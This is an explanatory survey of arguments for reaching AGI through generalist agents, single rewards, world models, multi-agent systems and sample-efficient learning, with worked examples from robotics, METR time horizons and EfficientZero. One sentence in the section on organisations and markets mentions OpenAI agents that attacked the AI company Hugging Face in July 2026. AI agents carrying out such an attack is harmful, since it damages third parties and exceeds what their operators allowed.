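Examples of robots succeeding at familiar tasks in unfamiliar places are much easier to find than examples of robots succeeding at tasks nobody has shown them. π0.5, a 2025 model from the American company Physical Intelligence, could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, after training on data from about a hundred other homes. Its training had covered cleaning, but not the layouts of these homes.

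Generalist agents have usually needed a modest amount of extra data to learn new tasks. DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023), a robot agent trained with Gato's procedure, learned each new real-world task from 100 to 1,000 demonstrations. It could then practise the task and record its attempts as training data for the next version. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, could learn some short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. These results roughly match the prediction of the generalist argument. Physical Intelligence made that prediction explicitly when it announced its first model, comparing a generalist robot to a person who learns a new skill quickly by drawing on a lifetime of experience.

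The company's π0.7, from April 2026, sometimes needs no demonstrations. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues describe building it from a language model that can read images and a smaller network that produces the movements. They trained it on good and bad demonstrations, failures by earlier robots, videos of people and material from the web. Mixing all this carelessly would do harm. For example, if half the examples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that averages them will steer the robot into it.

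Ai and colleagues therefore label each example with how well and how fast the robot did the task and whether it made a mistake. When the robot is working, they can ask it for the best quality. The prompt also breaks a job into steps, such as opening the fridge door. For each step, a separate world model can generate a picture of how the scene should look a moment later, and the robot tries to make the scene match it.

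With this method, π0.7 folded a T-shirt using a robot for which it had no laundry data. It did as well as expert human operators did the first time they controlled that robot remotely. It could also load a sweet potato into an air fryer after a person talked it through the steps. The company then used the record of this coaching to train part of the system to give the instructions itself.

Physical Intelligence describes these results as the first signs of compositional generalisation, which means combining known parts into something new. The generalist argument depends on this ability. Suppose a household has 10 actions, 100 objects and 20 places, which give 20,000 possible tasks. An agent that learns these 130 parts separately and can combine them needs far fewer examples than one that must practise every task, and each new part it learns lets it do many new tasks. But combining parts doesn't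 help with a task that needs a part the agent hasn't learned, such as a new kind of movement or an unfamiliar concept.

The evidence from π0.7 is impressive, but it comes from the company that sells the model. The model had also been trained on folding by other robots, and it needed coaching to use the air fryer. Ai and colleagues report that earlier models of this kind often couldn't even perform all the tasks they had trained on without fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in October that lets other companies use its latest models. Customers upload data from their own robots and fine-tune the model on it, so the company still expects them to need task-specific data for dependable work.

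Agents in video games have made similar progress. In November 2025 Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2, which follows instructions in three-dimensional games using the same screen view and controls as a human player. It could carry out some instructions in games it had not trained on, partly because, according to DeepMind, it could apply concepts such as mining from one game to another. DeepMind also said that the agent still struggled with long, multi-step tasks and remembered only a short stretch of play.

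SIMA 2 and Gemini Robotics are built on Google's Gemini models, and π0.7 on a smaller related model. Gato was trained from scratch and learned little from its text and images, while these successors get much of their general knowledge from a pretrained model. Their results support the premise that broad training makes new tasks easier, at least when those tasks combine familiar parts. They are weak evidence that training one agent on many tasks is a route to AGI separate from scaling, because nobody has built comparable agents without large-scale pretraining.

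### One reward in a rich world

David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program, proposed another version of the single-agent claim with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Rich Sutton in *Reward Is Enough* (2021). They argued that an agent needs only one reward, rather than a long list of tasks, if its environment is rich enough that earning the reward takes many abilities.

Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot whose only reward is for cleanliness. To keep the kitchen clean, the robot has to recognise dirt, handle fragile dishes and remember where things belong. It would also do better if it could persuade the children to make less mess, which requires language and some understanding of people. The researchers argue that nobody has to specify these abilities, because an agent that maximises its reward will develop whatever abilities the reward requires. They suggest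 that a powerful enough RL agent in a complex environment would become generally intelligent in this way.

In this form, the claim is hard to deny but doesn't predict much. If an environment rewards only agents with general intelligence, then an agent that earns the maximum reward has general intelligence. It is unclear whether any real learning method would find such behaviour in a reasonable time, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience it would take. A household robot that starts by moving at random might do a lot of damage before it learned to hold a conversation.

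Peter Vamplew and colleagues raised a different objection in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). A scalar reward is a single number, whereas people and animals have several drives that can conflict. Designers usually combine goals by giving each a weight and adding them up, but this makes some reasonable compromises impossible to choose. Suppose a robot can be fast but careless (scoring 1 for speed and 0 for safety), safe but useless (0 and 1), or moderately fast and safe (0.45 on both). With weights w and 1 − w, the compromise always scores 0.45 and the better of the two extremes scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights makes the robot pick the compromise.

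Vamplew and colleagues want agents to track several rewards separately, which would also let an agent adjust when people's priorities change. They think an AGI maximising one number would be dangerous even if it were possible. A defender can correctly answer that a cleverer formula, such as rewarding the lower of the two scores at the end of the job, would select the compromise in this example. But somebody would still have to find the right formula for everything an AGI does. The objection gives more reason to worry about the goals such an agent would pursue than to doubt that it could be intelligent.

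In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton predict that agents will learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards drawn from measurable results such as exam marks or a person's heart rate. They expect this experience to eventually provide far more data than people have written. They point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, which started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and then generated 100 million more. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to build a system that learns this way.

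Learning from experience avoids the limit on human text, but it can take an enormous amount of experience. AlphaZero, Silver's best-known example of a program that learned without human games, played about 44 million games against itself to master chess. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000, less than half a per cent as many. Not every such method needs this much experience. EfficientZero, a later program built on similar ideas, learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. AlphaZero could play so many games because a computer can simulate chess very quickly, whereas a kitchen robot or an agent running a business gets its experience at the speed of the real world.

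AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so it was also not one agent with many skills. The argument in *Reward Is Enough* depends on a general learning method producing a general agent, which it doesn't necessarily do.

### What a general agent must contain

Jonathan Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. To meet their definition, an agent's chance of success must be close to the best possible for every goal in a large set, including goals with many steps. If the best possible chance is 80 per cent and the agent may fall short by a tenth of that, it must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time.

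The proof shows how to recover an agent's model of its environment from its choices. Suppose a robot's grip slips on a wet glass 30 per cent of the time, and an experimenter wants to know whether the robot has learned this. The experimenter tells the robot to try to lift the glass 100 times, and to choose beforehand whether its grip will slip at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The robot meets its goal if it chooses correctly. A competent robot chooses the more likely option, so it chooses "more than" when *k* is 10 and "at most" when *k* is 60. It switches when *k* is around 30, which shows that it estimates the chance of slipping at about 30 per cent. The experimenter can repeat this for every action in every situation to recover a complete model of how the environment behaves. The estimates are more accurate when the goals are longer and the agent is more competent.

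The argument applies only to goals that take many steps. An agent that always chooses the best immediate result can do well without a world model, because it never has to consider what happens later. The original proof also assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that can observe only part of it.

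The theorem supports LeCun's view that an intelligent agent needs a world model, at least if intelligence includes reaching varied long-term goals. But it also implies that developers don't have to build one in separately, since any training that produces a general agent will also have produced a world model. The New York taxi network is consistent with the theorem, since it had no coherent map and performed poorly with detours.

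In practice, it may still help to train an agent to predict what it will see. Gato wasn't trained to predict observations, but Gallouédec and colleagues gave this prediction a small weight in the loss when they trained JAT on six tasks. The average score rose from 94.5 to 99.1 per cent of the expert's. The benefit disappeared when the weight was much larger, apparently because prediction then competed with learning to act. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. An agent with more varied goals can therefore safely ignore fewer properties.

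The theorem doesn't support the claim that training on many tasks is enough for AGI. It proves only that an agent already competent across many goals contains a world model. It doesn't establish which training produces such an agent, how many tasks that would take, or whether an agent with an accurate model of one environment will cope in another. For example, an agent could meet every condition of the theorem in a simulated kitchen and know nothing about offices.

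## Agents built from language models, alone and in groups

Gato learned to act mostly by imitating recordings of other agents. Since 2023, developers have more often started with a language model trained mainly on text and given it tools, memory and a program that runs it repeatedly until a job is finished. With this approach, supporters of the generalist claim no longer need recordings of every kind of task, because they expect the model to have learned enough about most work to do it once it can act.

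### How an agent works through a task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe an agent as a loop:

- action: a_t = π(h_t)
- result: o_t = E(a_t)
- new history: h_(t+1) = h_t followed by (a_t, o_t)

Here h_t is everything that has happened up to step t, beginning with the instructions. The language model, π, takes this history as input and outputs an action, such as a web search or a command. The environment, E, returns a result. Software adds the action and its result to the history, and the model runs again.

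Suppose a shop's invoicing program sometimes charges tax twice, and the owner asks a language model to fix it. Without tools, the model can only explain how such faults usually arise, because it can't see the code. With a search tool and permission to open files, it can find the lines that calculate tax. A plan lets it reproduce the fault, find the cause, change the code and test the change, in that order. Memory matters once the history of the work is too long for the model to take in, because the software then cuts part of it, and an agent that kept no notes may search the same files again. The agent checks its work by running the program on old invoices and comparing the totals.

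An early mistake can make an agent's later steps useless. If the agent opens an out-of-date copy of the program, it may diagnose and repair that copy correctly while the shop keeps charging tax twice. The check won't reveal the mistake if the agent runs it on the same copy.

### Why long tasks are hard

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *k* steps without a mistake with probability *p*^*k*. Raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent a step increases the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake from 37 to 90 per cent, but the chance of completing 1,000 steps at the higher reliability is still only 37 per cent.

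Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, apply the formula to a purchasing job with six steps, from finding suppliers to verifying delivery. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain works 53 per cent of the time, and at 80 per cent a step it works 26 per cent of the time. Their figure for each step describes the websites and other systems the agent relies on, which may list stock that has sold out or respond too slowly. Even a perfect agent would face these failures. (Both researchers work for Alibaba, whose business includes the kind of supply platform they recommend as a setting for agents.)

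As Ding and Wang state, the formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that the agent never retries. An agent that checks its work breaks both assumptions. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten. Only 0.1 per cent of steps then stay wrong, so the chance of finishing 100 steps is again 90 per cent. Retries take time and money, and the benefit of checking depends on the kind of mistake. An agent can rerun a failed search, but it can't take back a payment, and if it misread the instructions at the start, it may misread them again when it checks.

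The formula can also be too pessimistic when errors cluster. An agent might understand 99 jobs in 100 and do every step of them correctly, but get every step of the remaining job wrong. Its reliability per step would be 99 per cent, and so would its chance of finishing a 100-step job. Per-step reliability therefore isn't enough to determine how well an agent does long jobs, so researchers have to measure that directly.

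### METR's time horizons

METR measures how long a task can be before an AI system fails at it half the time. It estimates how long each task takes skilled people, then runs AI agents on the same tasks, most of which involve software. It fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about eight doublings in three years.

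The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and the agent may need much less time. The agent also fails half its attempts at tasks of that length, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can replace someone for two working days. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of about an hour and an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures fit a curve on which the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. If a model with a 16-hour horizon followed the same curve, it would be 80 per cent reliable on four-hour tasks, but 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

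The gap between METR's 50 and 80 per cent horizons is roughly what compounding errors would produce. If an agent ran a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each minute a task takes a human, a one-hour horizon at 50 per cent would imply a 19-minute horizon at 80 per cent. This suggests that the models of early 2025 did not yet correct their errors well enough to stop them from compounding. It doesn't prove that errors are independent, since METR averages over tasks of very different difficulty.

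METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound. It also did not consider its June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for forecasts of AGI, because most involve software and have clear goals that a program can score. A long time horizon on these tasks is strong evidence of ability in software work, but weaker evidence of ability to run a clinic or negotiate a contract.

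Partial credit can make an agent look more useful than it is. An agent that always got nine tenths of the way through a task would score 90 per cent for progress and zero for completed tasks. So a high partial score on a test such as OSWorld 2.0 (2026), in which agents operate a computer, doesn't mean that the agent can finish the work alone.

### Whether the loop adds ability

Kim and colleagues count a task as "agentic" only if the best method that interacts with the environment does substantially better than the best single response. If interaction achieves 60 per cent and a single response 15 per cent, then three quarters of the performance depends on interaction. The loop adds something in this sense, because the model couldn't have repaired the code without opening it, however much it knew about tax.

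Most of the improvement since 2023 probably came from improvements to the models, including RL that taught them to use tools and recover from mistakes, though it is less clear how much came from better loops. METR ran both GPT-4 and Mythos Preview as agents with tools, and Mythos Preview could do tasks hundreds of times longer. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, average performance improved with the underlying model's capability under every arrangement they tried.

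An AGI could be a whole system, so whether the ability lies in the model or in the software around it matters for forecasts but not for the definition. If this software adds a great deal, a clever arrangement of today's models might be enough for AGI, but if it mainly brings out what a model can already do, developers need better models. The evidence favours the second view, although much of a model's ability is unusable without tools or memory. Notes in a file let an agent remember a fact, but they are a poor substitute for continual learning when it has to acquire a difficult skill.

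### The case for a system of specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, that a system of agents can do what no single model can. They think the world's tasks fall into distinct types, and that one model trained on all of them has to compromise. Specialists avoid this compromise if a router sends each task to the right one, and they can pass results to each other for complex work.

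They call the compromise the "Average Trap". For a model with one parameter, the extra loss is approximately

penalty = Σ (α_k / 2) · H_k · (θ − θ_k)²

where α_k is the share of task k in the training data, θ_k is the best parameter value for that task, θ is the value the model ends up with, and H_k measures how sharply the loss rises away from the best value. Suppose a model multiplies its input by θ, one task requires doubling numbers, and an equally common task requires tripling them. With H_k = 2 for both, the best compromise is 2.5, which is wrong for both tasks and gives a penalty of 0.25.

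A model with a second parameter could avoid this problem by using 2 when instructed to double and 3 when instructed to triple. Large networks have billions of parameters and take the instructions as input, so different tasks don't necessarily require conflicting values for the same parameters. Such conflicts do happen in practice, as the negative transfer in Gato's experiments showed. But the proof assumes the point in dispute, that each task has its own best setting and no setting suits them all.

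The second part of the argument is that learning takes more data as the number of dimensions, or features that can vary independently, rises. Liao and colleagues assume that a single model's error falls as N^(−1/D), where N is the number of training examples and D is the dimension of everything the model might encounter. For K specialists with perfect routing, the error is about K · N^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the hardest single job. If D = 10, d = 2, K = 5 and the target error is 0.1, then, ignoring constants, the single model needs 10 billion examples and the specialists need 2,500 in total.

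This advantage arises because the specialists are given the division of the world into simple jobs, while the single model has to learn as if there were no such structure. A large network could discover the structure from its data, and some single models have a built-in router. In a mixture-of-experts model, a learned component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues accept such models as a case of their own routing argument, but reply that agents can also use tools and work in several stages.

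Liao and colleagues also estimate the effect of the router's mistakes, which become more common as the number of specialists, K, grows. They conclude that an intermediate number of specialists is best. But with d held fixed, both terms in their formula rise with K, so under the formula a single agent is best. An intermediate number can be best only if dividing the work more finely also makes the hardest job simpler.

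When specialist agents pass work to each other, the paper multiplies the total error by a factor that depends on how they are connected. Three agents in a row more than triple an incoming error if each enlarges it by half, but reduce it to an eighth if each halves it. It is therefore sensible to put checks after long chains and before important decisions. But the theorem that agents do better assumes that someone has already divided the job into simple parts and connected the agents well.

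Even if every assumption held, the result would fall short of AGI because it covers a fixed number of task types. A new type of task has no specialist, and the theorem doesn't cover how one would be created. The coding agents that Liao and colleagues cite as early successes, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, run on large general-purpose models, so they are weak evidence for replacing such models with small specialists. When groups of agents fail, Liao and colleagues blame poor design. That may be correct in many cases, but it lets them keep their claim after any failure, just as asking for one more round of scaling does for the claim that scaling is enough.

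### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

A group of general-purpose agents avoids some of these problems and might do what a single one can't. Kim and colleagues tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, comparing a single agent with four kinds of group. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. The second had a coordinator, the third let all the agents debate, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion. Every setup had the same tools, instructions and total compute, so each agent in a group could take fewer steps than an agent working alone.

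| Type of task | Best group compared with one agent | Worst group compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The percentages are relative changes. With a coordinator, for example, the average score in financial analysis rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

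The financial tasks suited groups because agents could search news and company filings at the same time. A single agent had to search them one after another and didn't get through enough of either. In Minecraft, an agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. Groups gave the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately. They then used much of their budget on messages.

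Even if agents spend no time communicating, the steps of a job that must happen in sequence limit how much time extra agents can save. If a job takes one agent 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are sequential steps, 100 agents need at least 10.9 hours and a million agents still need more than 10. The sequential part may be short in a proof search with many possible approaches, but it is long in writing one consistent argument, where each page depends on the last.

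Groups also differed in how they handled mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the runs that errors spread 17.2-fold among agents working separately, but only 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work. These figures measure the extra work caused by failures of coordination. The rate of failed tasks rose far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The separate agents didn't vote on or compare their answers, so their poor results aren't evidence against groups that do.

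Across the experiments, adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time, though there were exceptions. On office tasks, for example, a debating group did slightly better than a single agent, which already scored 63 per cent. The statistical model behind the finding explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results, and two of the six tests used only 20 problems each. The experiments also held total compute fixed, so they don't show what a group could do with more.

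### What more agents have added since

The models in that study included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers had to organise these models into groups mainly through written instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that such arrangements wouldn't last. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes interviews in which OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explained that the company now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for exchanging messages. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run.

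The number of agents may have had little to do with that result. Brown gave less than 10 per cent of the credit to using many agents and most of it to the underlying model. He said 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not paid for the comparison. Anthropic did vary the number when it tested Claude Opus 5.5. Going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

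Toby Ord has estimated how much faster groups of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol work than a single agent. He uses a formula from economics in which *n* agents work *n*^λ times as fast as one, and λ would be 1 if they never duplicated or obstructed each other's work. He puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7, close to estimates for human teams. If the same range applied to the Navier–Stokes run, 10,000 agents would have worked 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would have needed between one and six years, while the group would have used about 100 years of combined working time. This is worthwhile for anyone who wants the answer within a week, but it doesn't show that the group could solve a problem that a single agent never could.

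In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam makes the same distinction between speed and difficulty. Extra agents let a company solve many problems sooner, but he finds that they help much less with harder problems. If output grew as the 0.5th power of the number of agents, doubling output would take four times as many agents. At the 0.1th power, it would take 1,024 times as many. Naam thinks the best evidence on larger teams suggests even slower growth, either logarithmic or flattening completely. He acknowledges that this evidence is limited and expects to revise his view as more experiments appear.

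In September 2026, however, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that groups outscored single agents on some tests even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. There was one task that only the group ever finished. Understanding AI, which reports the study, considers it an open question whether this holds beyond a few examples. A group can certainly help when there is more text than one model can take in at once, because the agents can divide it up and each keep their own part in view.

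Larger groups can also do worse. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a game in which each agent sees one piece of a hidden flag and the group has to work out which country it belongs to. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then fell, because extra agents could add support for a wrong answer as well as the right one. In tests of app development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight. This second result is about token use, so a larger group might still be worth the extra tokens.

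### The comparison with organisations and markets

People have faced the same coordination problems, yet human organisations achieve far more than individuals. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl says that superintelligence has existed in collective form for thousands of years. Organisations reduce communication by not having everyone talk to everyone. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, but they need only 99 connections if one of them coordinates the rest. Markets can reduce communication further, because a baker needs to know the price and quality of flour but not how the farmer grew the wheat. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests learning from the growth of firms, where size brings both savings and new costs.

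The comparison with companies supports the claim about AGI less than it first appears to. Every adult in a company can already learn unfamiliar work, so the success of companies shows that general intelligences achieve more together, not that agents lacking this ability would gain it by joining a group. A brain is a closer precedent, since no single neuron can do intellectual work, but nobody knows how to connect today's agents to get a similar result.

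Human colleagues also bring different knowledge and make different mistakes. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of one another, as Understanding AI points out, and copies tend to share blind spots. Suppose 101 agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time, no better than one agent, if they all make the same errors. On a question that each gets right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of agents with independent errors is right about 2 per cent of the time. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) responds to hopes for collective superintelligence with the general objection that groups can also be collectively stupid.

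A market can correct such errors if buyers can tell good work from bad, because bad suppliers then lose business. Ding and Wang argue that markets between AI agents would also need reliable ways to verify identity, price and results. Competition among agents could work well when a program or a delivered product provides the test. But if the seller, the buyer and the inspector are all copies of one model, the inspector may accept the seller's mistake for the same reason the seller made it.

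## The argument that sample-efficient learning is enough

Supporters of the sample-efficiency claim think people are general because they can learn unfamiliar work efficiently. A new employee usually picks up a job within months, from some instruction and a modest number of attempts. Nobody is born able to keep accounts or repair engines, but most people could learn to do either. On this view, a machine that learned as efficiently as people do, over the same range of tasks, could learn any job. It would then be an AGI, or would become one soon after it started work.

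People are proof that sample-efficient learning is physically possible. But a machine might learn very efficiently in one field and not at all in others, and a machine that could learn every job might not yet be able to do any of them.

### Who claims that it is enough

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is their most fundamental problem. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every contest problem they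 can find and then generate more. He thinks this may be why a model can do well on hard tests and still, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug and then bring back the first.

Sutskever uses "generalisation" to mean more than learning from little data. Patel pointed out that models are also harder to teach than people. A senior researcher can train a junior one by talking through problems and demonstrating their own way of working, whereas developers have to build a series of scored tasks to train a model. Sutskever added that what people learn is much more robust than what models learn.

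Sutskever considered whether evolution could explain the difference. It may well have given people a head start in seeing and moving, since their ancestors needed both for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. He concluded that people probably have a better way of learning. He said he had ideas about what it is but would not describe them, so outsiders can't judge whether they would work.

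Sutskever came close to claiming that sample-efficient learning would be enough. He objected to the term AGI, saying that "a human being is not an AGI" because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He imagined building something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little but can go and become a programmer or a doctor. Patel asked whether he meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and whether that would be superintelligence. Sutskever said yes. But his claim assumes that the machine can learn every job, and he expects a period of trial and error after its release.

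A few days later, Sutskever made a weaker claim. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote on X that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing. On this view, better learning is necessary but may not be sufficient.

In 2019, Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence to guide research. He was not making a forecast, and he said that his was not the "one true" definition. His definition makes it true that a machine has human-like intelligence if it learns as efficiently as people across the tasks people can learn.

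Patel described two ways an efficient learner might become superintelligent. It might become good at AI research and improve its own learning method. Or copies of it might learn different jobs across the economy and combine what they had learned in a way human minds can't. He added that perhaps neither would happen.

### Chollet's measure

In a simplified form of Chollet's formula, each task contributes

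value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen range of tasks. Value is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task, and skill is the level that counts as solving it. The full formula also gives a lower score to a system that reaches this level only some of the time.

Chollet defines the other three terms using algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Priors are the share of the task's shortest solution that the system contains when it starts. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, as a proportion of that solution's length. If a slow learner needs to receive the same information several times before absorbing it, each time counts.

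Difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that gets everything right in training. If that program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero. Chollet gives an example with labelled points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled false and 0.15 is labelled true, so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. The rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also labelled true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

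Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems each start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2, and the difficulty for both is 0.5. The faster learner needs 300 bits of relevant information, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The slower one needs 800 bits because much of it has to be repeated, and its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. A third system may be the best of the three at the task, but its developers built in 900 bits of the solution. At most 100 bits are missing, so its difficulty can't exceed 0.1 and its ratio can't exceed 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11.

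Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. To compare systems in practice, Chollet recommends choosing ones with similar priors and measuring how much experience each needs to reach the same level of skill on the same tasks.

Under the formula, generality raises a system's score only if the range of tasks is wide. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks of equal value. A specialist scores 10 on each of ten board games and can't learn anything else, while a slower generalist scores 1 on every task. The specialist is ten times as intelligent as the generalist if the range is only the board games, but a tenth as intelligent over all 1,000 tasks, where it averages 0.1. Chollet defines a system's scope as the valued tasks it is able to learn, so averaging over that scope alone would hide the specialist's narrowness. He therefore says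 a comparison with people makes sense only for a system that can learn the same range of tasks as a typical person.

This makes the claim that sample-efficient learning is enough less useful as a guide to building AGI. "Learns efficiently" describes a rate of learning, and the argument depends mostly on the words "any task". A machine that efficiently learned everything people can learn would be very close to an AGI by definition, but knowing this doesn't help engineers get from efficiency on some tasks to efficiency on all of them.

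Some also dispute whether the formula measures the right thing. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* has always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring skills is a process. Someone who shares this view may care more about what a machine can do than about how little practice it needed.

### Solomonoff induction and the cost of computing

Chollet's formula leaves out how much computation a learner uses. This matters because a method known since the 1960s makes nearly ideal use of data, but no computer can run it.

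Ray Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence, such as a string of 0s and 1s, by considering every program that could have produced it. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so short programs count for much more than long ones. Each new digit eliminates the programs that did not predict it. The method then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that predict each possible next digit, and picks the digit with the larger total.

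Suppose a program 1,000 bits long generates the sequence. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−1000), and the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. When the method predicts the wrong digit, the programs that predicted the right one hold at most half of the remaining weight, and the method discards all the others. Each mistake therefore at least halves the total weight. The method never discards the program that generates the sequence, so the total never falls below 2^(−1000), and the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes even if the sequence never ends.

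A similar result holds when the source involves chance. If K is the length of the shortest program that calculates the source's probabilities, then

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K

where the error at each step is the gap between the predicted and the true probability of the next digit. For a source of 1,000 bits, the total can't exceed about 347, however long the sequence. The method doesn't need anyone to tell it in advance what kind of pattern to look for. (K does depend on the programming language, and a badly chosen language makes every useful program longer.)

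The method can't run on any computer because some programs run forever without producing another digit, and no general procedure can identify all of them. A version limited to short programs and short running times is possible but far too slow to be practical. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would take about 80,000 years to test them all.

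Efficient use of data is not enough if it takes too much computing. Chollet acknowledges that researchers may want to add other kinds of efficiency to his measure, including computing, time, energy and risk. Sutskever told Patel that human neurons may do more computing than people think, which could make it harder to build a machine that learns as people do.

### EfficientZero and two hours of Atari

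Some systems learn from very little data. In the Atari 100k test, an agent gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games, or about two hours of play per game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the average human score under this limit.

EfficientZero learns a model of the game and plans in it. One network turns the screen into a list of numbers that describes the current state, and another predicts how an action would change that state. The agent also learns to estimate which actions are promising and how well the game is likely to go from each state. Before it acts, it tries many sequences of actions in the model, concentrating on those that look good or that it has hardly explored. It prefers the action it explored most often, and training adjusts the network to suggest such moves sooner.

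EfficientZero is based on DeepMind's MuZero, which did poorly when Ye and colleagues gave it only two hours of play per game. They made three changes, one of which gives the system more information to learn from at each step. MuZero learns its model only from rewards and its own estimates of moves and outcomes, which provide little information. EfficientZero also compares the state it predicted with the state it computes from the next real screen, which provides hundreds of numbers to learn from. Without this change, its average score fell from 194 to 88 per cent of the human score.

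The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In the game Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say exactly when the point will be lost. The third change lets EfficientZero learn more from recordings of old games, in which it played worse than it does now. It uses fewer of the recorded rewards from older games and runs a new search in its model to estimate how the game would continue.

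Researchers score agents on this test with the formula

(agent − random) / (human − random)

where "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random and "human" is the score of a person who has also had about two hours to practise. EfficientZero had a mean of 194.3 per cent and a median of 109.0 per cent. It beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. DeepMind's older DQN agent had achieved similar averages, but with 500 times as much data.

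The mean makes EfficientZero look more consistent than it was. In Breakout it scored 414 points to the human player's 30.5, a human-normalised score of 1,432 per cent, and this one game accounts for 55 of the 194 percentage points in the mean. In Private Eye it scored 97 points to the human player's 69,571, a human-normalised score of 0.1 per cent.

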